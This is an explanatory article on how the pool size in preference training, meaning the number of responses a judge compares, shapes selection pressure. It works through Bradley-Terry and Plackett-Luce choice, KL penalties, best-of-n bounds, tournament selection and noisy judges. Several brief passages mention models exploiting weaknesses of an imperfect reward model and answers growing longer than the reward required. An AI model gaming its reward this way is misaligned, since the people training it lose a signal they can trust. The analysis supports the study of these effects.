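# How the number of responses compared at once changes selection pressure in preference training

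## What is the comparison pool, and where does it appear in preference training?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model according to judgments about which of its answers are better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to pin down in a single correct answer.

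The comparison pool is the set of responses to one prompt that a judge compares with each other. The pool size, n, is the number of responses in the pool. It must be at least 2, and published recipes use values from 2 to 30. Each extra response takes computing time to generate and time or money to judge, and the choice of n can also change what the model learns.

### One prompt, from question to update

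Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants an answer fit for a ten-year-old. The model generates four responses, A, B, C and D, which differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A judge then compares them. The judge may be a human labeler, a language model that grades the responses, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier preference data to score responses. The verdict becomes training data, and an optimization step changes the model's weights to make responses like the favoured ones more probable.

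The standard form of this procedure comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes three steps. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on labelers' example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Second, labelers ranked sets of model responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Only this step uses a comparison pool. Third, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable.

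Later recipes moved the comparison pool to other points in training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on preference pairs, each made of a chosen and a rejected response, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the best response in each pool. Group-based reinforcement learning, such as the widely used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of responses to each prompt during training and credits each response according to how it compares with the rest of its group.

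### Rewards, choice probabilities and distance from the reference model

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. In this example, the four responses about the sky have rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. The predictions below depend only on the differences between these rewards, so adding 10 to all four would not change them.

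The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in reward into a chance of winning a comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, a judge of this kind prefers A about 73% of the time. Under this model, then, judgments will sometimes disagree, and it is normal for a judge to be torn between two close responses.

For more than two responses there is the Plackett-Luce model. It makes the chance of picking a response first proportional to the exponential of its reward:

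P(A first) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D)))

Here, A has a 64% chance of being chosen first. To get a full ranking, the model removes the first choice and applies the same rule to the remaining responses, so the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or about 31%. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The reference model is the model as it stood before the training step in question, and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. Writing p for the trained model's probabilities and q for the reference model's,

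KL(p, q) = sum over responses y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

If the reference model gives two responses a 50% chance each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a weight that the developer sets. The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect, and a model that drifts too far may, as Liu and colleagues put it, exploit the weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. For a fixed prompt, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible solution as p(y) proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the reference model can produce only the four sky responses, each with equal probability, then with β = 1 the solution gives A 64%,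 B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. The pool size n does not appear in this formula, so β and the rewards determine how strongly training favors high-reward responses, whereas in some other recipes n also affects this.

### Generated, seen together, trained on

"Number of responses" can mean how many the model generates, how many the judge evaluates together, or how many enter the training loss (the quantity that the optimizer minimizes). In the preference stage of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, the model generates 16 responses to each prompt. The judge, a language model that reasons in words before it scores, evaluates two at a time, and all 16 then enter the loss.

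Comparing every pair of the 16 responses to a prompt would take 120 calls to the judge. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16 calls. Each response appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two scores. The pool size is still 16 because the update compares all 16 rewards with one another, even though the judge reads only two responses at a time.

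Other developers use the judge differently on the same kind of group. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs to keep the training signal high quality. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes four options for n responses: scoring each alone, comparing all pairs in both orders, comparing every response with one randomly chosen "pivot", or showing the judge a longer list. With 16 responses, comparing all pairs in both orders takes 240 comparisons, while the pivot scheme takes 30. NVIDIA has since changed its own method. For the chat-focused teacher model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge compares each response with one fixed response from an outside model, Gemma 4 31B, and no longer compares the responses with each other.

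The opposite mistake is to treat the number of responses generated as the pool size. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generates 30 responses to each prompt, one from each of 30 models, and compares ways of choosing two to form a preference pair. Picking two at random and asking the judge which is better gives a pool of two, and the other 28 responses have no influence. Asking the judge to grade all 30 and pairing the best with the worst gives a pool of 30. The loss receives one pair either way. One of the paper's own methods falls in between. A reward model that needs less compute than the judge predicts scores for all 30, the method picks one response likely to be good and one likely to be bad, and the judge sees only those two. If we count only the responses the judge sees, n is 2, but the method selected those two from all 30.

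Preference pairs can also be formed without a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) takes the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model's answer is better.

### Five uses of the same four responses

The sky responses can enter training in at least five ways. Assume for the moment a judge who always orders them correctly.

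With one random pair, the developer draws two of the four responses, say B and D, and trains the model to prefer B. A appears in only half of the six possible pairs, and the average reward gap within a pair is 1.67. This is training with n = 2, even though the model generated four responses.

If training uses only the winning response, the model learns to imitate A, and B, C and D are discarded. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes this method, in which a reward model picks the best of a batch of outputs and that output is added to the fine-tuning data.

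With a best-and-worst pair, A is the chosen response and D is the rejected one, a gap of 3. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of Japanese and English models, uses this method. Its developers sampled four responses per prompt, had a judge model score each one separately, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For helpfulness prompts, they kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, so some pools of four yielded no training data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a common variant that keeps the best response as the chosen one but picks the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring responses. For the sky responses, this reduces the average gap to 2.

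A full ranking keeps the order A, B, C, D. The developer can fit a Plackett-Luce model to this ranking or split it into six pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that rankings are often split into pairs.

Relative scores use all four responses and preserve the differences between their rewards. The mean reward is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and −1.5 for D. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of A and B and lowers that of C and D, with the strongest effects on A and D. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which would change the scores to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

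### Pool sizes in use, and the reasons for them

Papers often give little or no reason for their choice of n. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four responses, because a person who has already read and understood the prompt can judge several answers with little extra effort. They trained the reward model on these choices using the Plackett-Luce formula for the first choice. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses "in order to speed up comparison collection". A ranking of 4 contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, though pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated.

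According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's human labelers, by contrast, compared only two responses at a time, mainly because this let Meta collect a more diverse set of prompts. This is also an argument about cost, but it favors spending on more prompts rather than more judgments. To make the two responses less alike, Meta generated them with different variants of the model and at different sampling temperatures (a setting for how random the output is).

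UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew the four from a set of 17 models so that the answers would vary in style and quality. They had GPT-4 score all four at once so that its standards would not shift from one response to the next. These reasons explain how they filled and judged the pool, but not why they chose four responses.

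| Source | Generated | Seen together by the judge | In the loss | Reason given for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 4 | Spreads the cost of reading the prompt |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 4–9 | 4–9 | 4–9, as pairs | Faster collection |
| *Llama 2*, human comparisons | 2 | 2 | 2 | More diverse prompts |
| Cui and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 2 per pair | None for four |
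| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, rejection sampling | 10–30 | 1 | 1 | None |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, preference stage | 16 | 2 | 16 | None for 16; cost, for the circular comparisons |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 | 0 to 30, by method | 2 | Variety of content and quality |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4 | 1 | 2 per pair | None |

Training a single model may involve several of these pool sizes. For the chat portion of its fine-tuning data, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps the best of several candidates from another model. Its main reinforcement learning stage generates 16 responses per prompt. In a later distillation stage, specialized teacher models grade the student's output token by token. This stage generates only one response per prompt, and NVIDIA found no additional benefit from generating more. That makes sense because the teachers can grade each token without comparing the response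 to another one.

### Target, cost and noise

None of the reasons in the table concerns how far training will move the model, but *Llama 2* contains a hint that n matters for this too. Meta plotted the maximum and median reward among N samples, for N from 1 to 100. The median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising, so as N grows, a model trained to imitate the highest-reward sample is imitating one whose reward is further above the median.

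Here, the target of training means the model that a recipe would produce with unlimited prompts and perfect optimization. Changing n may change that target, or it may change only the resources needed to reach it or the noise in the signal, meaning how much estimates vary between batches of data.

When a model is trained to imitate winners, the size of the pool changes the target of training. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half of the time, and a judge always spots a correct answer. The winner is correct in 75% of pools of two and in about 94% of pools of four. Training on more prompts will not close that gap, because the two pool sizes give the model different targets to imitate.

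When rankings are used to train a reward model, the number of responses ranked at once does not seem to affect which responses the model favors. If the responses are independent draws from the same source, any pair taken from a ranking of nine is, considered by itself, a random pair. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data and full flexibility orders responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate. That order depends on where the candidates come from, but not on how many a labeler sees at once. This relies on the strong assumption that labelers judge a pair in a long list as they would judge it alone.

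For best-and-worst pairs and group scores, it is harder to tell whether a larger n changes the model that training is heading toward or only the compute and precision of getting there. A larger pool widens the gap between the two members of a pair, but DPO separately restrains how far the model moves from the reference model. A larger group gives a steadier mean to subtract, which seems only to reduce noise unless the recipe also divides by the group's standard deviation. The effect of n therefore has to be worked out separately for each use.

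## How much harder does selection push as the pool grows?

When a model is trained to imitate the response a judge picks from a pool of n, its target depends on n. A short calculation gives that target exactly if the responses are independent draws from the reference model and the judge always picks the one with the highest reward. Real judges make mistakes, which weaken selection, so for a given pool size, selection is strongest with a perfect judge.

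### The winner's distribution

Let F(t) be the probability that a single response from the reference model has a reward of t or less. The winner has a reward of t or less only if every response in the pool does. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(winner's reward ≤ t) = F(t)^n

If t is the median reward, F(t) is 0.5. A single response scores at or below the median half the time, but the winner of a pool of four does so only one time in 16.

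The same rule gives each response's chance of winning. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write this chance as the probability that the whole pool scores no higher than that response, minus the probability that the whole pool scores strictly lower. If the reference model produces each of the four answers about the sky 25% of the time, then with n = 2, A wins 44% of the time, B 31%, C 19% and D 6%. With n = 4, the figures are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.4%. A wins every pool that contains it, but it is missing from 32% of pools of four because the model can produce the same answer more than once.

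A real model can produce a vast number of different responses, each of them very unlikely. In that case it is easier to work with percentiles. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. As Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show, best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by

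n × u^(n−1)

With a pool of n = 4 responses, best-of-n makes the best response four times as likely, leaves the probability of a response at the 63rd percentile unchanged, and makes the median response half as likely. With n = 64, the best response becomes 64 times as likely, and every response below about the 94th percentile becomes less likely. Best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely as before.

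This multiplier depends on a response's rank, not on how much better it is than the others, so doubling every reward would leave best-of-n unchanged. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by contrast, the solution multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β), so doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β.

Because u^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) × ln u), best-of-n gives exactly the distribution that KL-penalized reinforcement learning would give if the reward were ln u and β were 1/(n−1). Choosing n therefore has much the same effect as choosing β. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, when no two responses tie, the two methods coincide exactly only if the reward has this logarithmic shape, up to a shift and a rescaling.

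### Win rate and KL divergence

A common measure of improvement is the win rate, the chance that the selected response beats one fresh response from the reference model. To find it, draw n + 1 responses, set one aside at random as the fresh one and let the others form the pool. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh response is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). The winner of the pool beats it the rest of the time:

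win rate = n / (n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound, because ties count as half a win and can only reduce the win rate. For the four sky answers and n = 4, the true win rate is 78%, while the formula gives 80%.

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the multiplier. That is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Among winners, u^n is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average of ln u equal to −1/n. The result is

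KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The first term is what the divergence would be if every winner came from the very top of the distribution. The second term corrects for most winners falling somewhat short of it.

The table includes two other measures. One is how many standard deviations the winner's expected reward is above the reference model's average, if rewards follow a normal distribution. The other is the chance that the winner ranks among the top 10% of the reference model's responses, which is 1 − 0.9^n.

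| Pool size n | Win rate | KL bound (nats) | Winner's expected reward (standard deviations) | Winner in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 34% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.42 | 57% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 81% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 99.9% |

If responses never tie, the win rates and divergences in the table are the same for every prompt, so best-of-n applies equal pressure even where the differences between responses are trivial. This is another difference from a KL penalty with a fixed β, under which the model moves far on prompts where rewards vary widely and hardly at all on prompts where every response scores about the same.

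### When the KL formula overstates the change

For several years, papers on best-of-n treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues used a model with two possible outputs to show that it is only an upper bound. The model produces each output half of the time, and the judge prefers one of them. As n grows, best-of-n produces the preferred output almost every time. That output's probability at most doubles, so the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps rising and reaches 3.17 at n = 64. The divergence for the four sky answers also has a limit. At n = 4 it is 0.59, close to the formula's 0.64, but it can never exceed ln 4, or 1.39.

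*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound in a way that makes the reason for the gap easier to see. The divergence between the largest of n random numbers from an exponential distribution and a single draw is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Any set of rewards can be produced by passing such numbers through a function that never reverses their order. Passing two random quantities through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them (the data processing inequality). If the function maps many different numbers to the same response, it erases some of the difference between the winner and an ordinary draw. The bound is exact only when nothing is erased, which requires rewards that vary continuously and never tie.

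The formula is accurate when the pool is unlikely to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For responses no likelier than one in a million and a pool of 16, that is less than 0.0005. Most long answers meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula gave a value well above the true divergence even at n of about 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look somewhat worse than it is, because they overstate its divergence.

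### Why each extra response adds less

A seventeenth response added to a pool of 16 has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best, and if it is, it usually wins by a small margin. With normally distributed rewards, adding a second response to the first raises the winner's expected reward by 0.56 standard deviations. Going from 16 responses to 64 raises it by 0.58, so those 48 responses add about as much as the second response did alone. Doubling the gain that a pool of 16 gives over a single response would take a pool of about 3,000.

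Once n is large, each doubling adds close to 0.69 nats of divergence, even as the reward gain shrinks. Going from one response to two adds 0.19 nats and raises the reward by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 adds 1.34 nats for about the same gain. Larger pools therefore require more computing and more movement away from the reference model for each unit of reward.

Mroueh proves that if the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation for normal rewards. This limit holds however the model is changed, so no training algorithm can exceed it. At the KL of best-of-16, the limit is a gain of 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 achieves 1.77. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as an exponential reweighting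 by reward whose strength, 1/β, grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln n).

How quickly returns diminish depends on the rewards, however. If a model answers correctly half of the time, expanding the pool beyond four adds little, because the winner of four is already right about 94% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the winner is right about 4% of the time with a pool of four, 15% with 16 and 47% with 64. Here the returns are nearly proportional to n until n approaches 100. A large pool is therefore much more useful for hard problems with checkable answers than for polishing answers that are mostly acceptable already.

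### Is best-of-n a good way to spend a given amount of change?

Best-of-n is close to the best way to reweight the reference model's responses for a given KL divergence.

Gui and colleagues find the distribution with the highest win rate for a given divergence. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(c × u), where u is again the percentile and the constant c depends on how much divergence is allowed. Best-of-n uses u^(n−1) instead, but the win rates barely differ. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the optimal distribution wins about 67.6% of the time and best-of-n 66.7%. This result assumes that rewards are continuous and that no two responses have the same reward. Win rate also ignores how much better the winning response is.

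Not all simple selection methods are this close to optimal. Beirami and colleagues analyze one that keeps sampling until a response passes a fixed reward threshold. With the threshold set at the top quarter of responses, it needs four draws on average, wins 87.5% of the time and has a divergence of 1.39. Best-of-n with n = 8 wins slightly more often, at 88.9%, with a lower divergence of 1.20, but needs twice as many draws. The threshold method is therefore better when compute is the main constraint, while best-of-n does more to keep the model close to the reference.

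The main theoretical result for average reward, rather than win rate, comes from Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024). *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* compares best-of-n with the distribution that has the highest average reward for a given KL divergence. As responses get longer, the divergence between the two, divided by response length, shrinks to zero.

The assumptions are strong. The model must choose each token (a word or piece of a word) independently of the ones before it, the reward must be a sum of separate rewards for each token, and the pool size n must grow exponentially with the length of the response. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response would need a pool of about 22,000. Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is closer to how language models work. They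 still need the reward to be a sum of local rewards and the pool to grow exponentially.

Some evidence suggests that the result holds more widely. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and found that best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal distribution for every n from 1 to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the gap could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

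A test on real language models gave a similar result. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the highest average reward that any method can reach at each level of divergence from the reference model, without assumptions about the model or the shape of the rewards. They estimate this limit from the reference model's samples and compare three methods with it on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, while models trained with PPO and GRPO fell well short.

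That comparison favors best-of-n in one respect, because best-of-n involved no training step that could go wrong. It generated n responses to each prompt and returned the winner. PPO and GRPO had to build the improvement into the model's weights, after which each answer requires generating only one response. The test shows that best-of-n is an excellent target for training, but not that a trained model would reach it.

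All of these results also treat the judge's reward as the quantity to maximize. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) find that with a learned, imperfect reward model, a well-chosen n still gives the best achievable win rate, but too large an n selects responses that the reward model overrates.

### Tournament selection in evolutionary computation

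Evolutionary computation has used the same mechanism for decades, and explicitly controls selection pressure by setting the size of the comparison. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and produces new generations by selecting, combining and mutating them. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random, copies the best one into the next generation's breeding pool, and repeats this until the pool is full. The number of candidates in each draw, called the tournament size, corresponds to n.

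*A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) works out how fast this process changes a population. Let Q be the share of individuals below some level of quality. A tournament produces a winner from that group only if all n entrants come from it, so after one generation the share is Q^n, which is the F^n rule again.

Their measure of selection pressure is takeover time, the number of generations that a single copy of the best individual needs to fill the population when selection is the only process at work. For a population of N individuals it is approximately

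(ln N + ln(ln N)) / ln n

For a population of 256, that gives a takeover time of 10.5 generations with tournaments of two, 5.2 with four, 3.5 with eight and 2.6 with 16. Takeover time is inversely proportional to the logarithm of tournament size, so here too each doubling shortens it by less than the one before. Goldberg and Deb caution that a real genetic algorithm must assemble good solutions from parts as well as pick the best of a fixed population. Selection that is too strong can fill the population with copies of a mediocre solution before better ones are assembled, a problem known as premature convergence.

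A second measure addresses what selection throws away. In the 1990s, Blickle and Thiele defined loss of diversity as the proportion of individuals that are never selected in a generation. Their formula for tournaments of size n was

n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

which gives 25% for tournaments of two, 47% for four and 70% for ten. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, simulated the process and found that the true losses were higher. In large populations, about 43% of individuals go unselected with tournaments of two, 56% with four and 73% with ten.

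The difference comes from chance. Blickle and Thiele compared the expected make-up of the population before and after selection, so they counted only the losses among individuals whose numbers selection tends to reduce. Good individuals can also be lost if no tournament happens to draw them. Even with a tournament size of one, where there is no competition, random resampling leaves out 37% of a large population. Competition raises that share by about 6 percentage points at size two, 19 at size four and 37 at size ten.

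For language models, Blickle and Thiele's original formula may be more useful than Motoki's correction. The correction counts individuals lost by chance from a finite population, whereas a language model can generate a response again even if it never appeared in a pool. The original formula also appears in Mroueh's paper as a bound on the total variation distance between best-of-n and the reference model, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With n = 4, best-of-n moves 47% of the probability from lower-ranked responses to higher-ranked ones.

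### Where the analogy fails

With tournament selection, a genetic algorithm copies an individual once for each tournament it wins, and an individual that wins none disappears unless mutation or recombination recreates it. Preference training instead adjusts weights that all of a language model's responses share, so training on one winner also changes the probability of similar responses, including ones the model has never generated and responses to other prompts. A losing response may become more likely if it resembles the winner.

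The F^n rule therefore describes the target of training but not necessarily the trained model. Gui and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the model on the winners. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would have beaten the original 89% of the time, but the fine-tuned model improved only marginally. They also trained models on preference pairs, using DPO and a related method called IPO. These models reached win rates comparable to those of the team's best method only by changing in ways that the reward did not require, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of their answers. Sampling eight responses and keeping the best, with no training, achieved a high win rate with little change in length.

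## What changes when the judge's choices are noisy?

A perfect judge always picks the response with the higher reward, however small the gap. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the chance of picking a response is proportional to its choice weight, exp(reward), so the judge sometimes picks a response with a lower reward, especially when the rewards are close. A response with three times the weight of another wins 75% of their direct comparisons.

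With a judge of this kind, a larger pool still strengthens selection, but only up to a limit set by the judge's noise.

### The update for a pool of n

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model learns from such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had image generators in mind, but the calculation is the same for text. Midjourney, for example, shows a user four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The picks end up in public datasets that developers may use to train later models.

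Suppose the model draws n responses independently from its current distribution p, the judge picks one, and the next model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly. To find how often the judge picks a particular response x, start with a pool that already contains it. Write w(x) for its choice weight and W for the total weight of the other n − 1 responses. The judge picks x with probability w(x) / (w(x) + W). Since x could occupy any of the n places in the pool, multiply by n, then average over everything the other responses could be:

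new p(x) = p(x) × H(x), where H(x) = average of n × w(x) / (w(x) + W)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so H lies between 0 and n. With a noisy judge, one round of selection always makes a response less than n times as likely as before, because the other responses in the pool keep some chance of winning. The perfect judge's multiplier, n × u^(n−1), reaches n for the very best response.

This ceiling matters most for rare, outstanding responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a choice weight of 100 and all the others have a weight of 1. Selection makes the outstanding response about twice as likely with a pool of two, 3.9 times as likely with four and 14 times with 16. With an unlimited pool it would become 91 times as likely, so the small pool is the main limit in this example. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small pool as a form of regularization, meaning that it limits how far training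 can move the model.

### An example with good and bad responses

When good responses are common, the judge's noise becomes the tighter limit on selection. Suppose half of a model's responses are good and half are bad, and the judge is three times as likely to choose a given good response as a given bad one in the same comparison.

With n = 2, a quarter of pools contain two good responses, half contain one good and one bad, and a quarter contain two bad. The judge picks the good response from a mixed pool 75% of the time, so its overall chance of picking a good response is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. With n = 4, the judge picks a good response 50% of the time if the pool contains one, 75% if it contains two and 90% if it contains three. Averaged over all possible pools, the chance is 0.694.

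| Pool size n | Perfect judge picks a good response | Noisy judge picks a good response | Odds of good to bad, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.694 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.724 | 2.63 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.738 | 2.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.750 | 3.00 |

A perfect judge comparing two responses does as well as this noisy judge would with an unlimited pool. For the noisy judge, adding a second response gives half of the maximum possible improvement, and a pool of four gives 78%. Each further doubling of the pool roughly halves the improvement still available.

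The KL divergence levels off as well. For the noisy judge, it is 0.03 nats at n = 2 and 0.08 at n = 4, and it cannot exceed 0.13. The perfect judge already reaches 0.13 at n = 2.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar general result. If rewards have an upper limit, one round raises the model's average choice weight by at least (n − 1)/n times the variance of the choice weights divided by the largest possible weight. Only the factor (n − 1)/n depends on the pool size n. It is 1/2 for a pool of two and 3/4 for a pool of four, and it never exceeds 1. The guarantee is weak when nearly all responses are equally good, because the variance is then small.

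### Why the pressure levels off

In a very large pool, the average weight of the other responses settles at the model's overall average. The multiplier H(x) then tends to w(x) divided by that average, provided the average is finite. In other words, the new distribution is proportional to

p(x) × exp(r(x))

This distribution is the solution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1. For the four answers about the sky, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the noisy judge picks A 38% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 12% when n = 2. As the pool grows, A's share approaches 64%, its share in that solution.

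The formula for H also implies that, at any pool size, one round of selection can multiply the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most the judge's odds of preferring the better one in a direct comparison. If the judge prefers good responses to bad ones at odds of 3 to 1, one round can at most triple the ratio of good to bad. A larger n brings the multiplier closer to three but never above it.

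*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to generate the Plackett-Luce judge's choices, which helps to explain why so many extra candidates add so little. In this version, the judge adds an independent random error to each reward and picks the response with the highest total. When the errors are drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long upper tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Plackett-Luce judge.

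A larger pool contains more good responses, but also more bad ones that the judge may overrate by chance. If the judge's errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, the highest of m errors is on average ln m larger than a single error, and just as variable. When half the pool is good, half is bad, and the two differ in quality by ln 3, the highest sum of quality and error rises by the same average amount in each half as the pool grows. The judge therefore still picks a bad response one time in four.

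The plateau therefore depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose they followed a normal distribution instead, scaled so that the judge still preferred a good response to a bad one 75% of the time. Very large errors would be rarer, and the judge would pick a good response from a pool of 64 about 91% of the time, compared with 75% under Plackett-Luce. That figure would approach 100% as the pool grew. It is hard to tell these two kinds of judge apart by comparing two responses at a time, yet large pools help much more when the errors are normal. The exact 75% ceiling is specific to the Plackett-Luce model, and a real judge may level off later or more gradually.

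### When raters disagree

The judge so far has a single reward for each response and makes noisy choices based on those rewards. Real raters also differ in taste. To represent these differences, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a second random term to each response's reward, then applies the Plackett-Luce rule to the resulting rewards.

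In a small pool, the extra variation in taste weakens selection. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of picking a good response from a pool of two falls from 0.625 to about 0.60. In an unlimited pool, the variation has no effect if its distribution is the same for every response, because it multiplies every average weight by the same factor. The limit is still p(x) × exp(r(x)), and the chance of a good response is still 0.75. A large pool can therefore average out variation in taste, but the choice itself remains random.

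Responses that divide raters more gain an advantage. In the unlimited pool, each response is weighted by the average of exp(reward) across raters, not the exponential of the average reward. Suppose half of the raters give one response a reward of 2 and the other half give it 0, while all raters give another response a reward of 1. Both have the same average reward, but the divisive response has 54% more weight, so selection from a large pool would favor it.

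This averaging also assumes, questionably, that taste varies independently for each response in the pool. A rater who likes short answers will favor every short answer in the pool. If one person judges each pool, a larger n gives that person's taste more influence over the winner, and only using many raters across prompts balances it out.

### Soft best-of-n: the same rule, used on purpose

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the Plackett-Luce rule to add noise to the choice by design. A reward model scores n responses, and the procedure returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows very large, the choice among the n responses approaches uniform. With λ = 1, it behaves like the noisy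 judge above.

With an unlimited pool, soft best-of-n produces a distribution proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/λ), so λ plays the part of β in reinforcement learning. Verdun and colleagues show how close a finite pool comes. The KL divergence between this exponentially reweighted distribution and the output of soft best-of-n is at most

ln(1 + C²/n)

where C is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) among the reference model's responses, divided by its mean. For large n this is close to C²/n, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, written O(1/n). In the good-and-bad example C² is 0.25, which gives bounds of 0.118 for a pool of two and 0.061 for four. The true divergences are 0.035 and 0.008. The paper presents the 1/n rate as the best possible in general, but in this example the divergence falls about fourfold with each doubling of n, so 1/n is better read as an upper limit.

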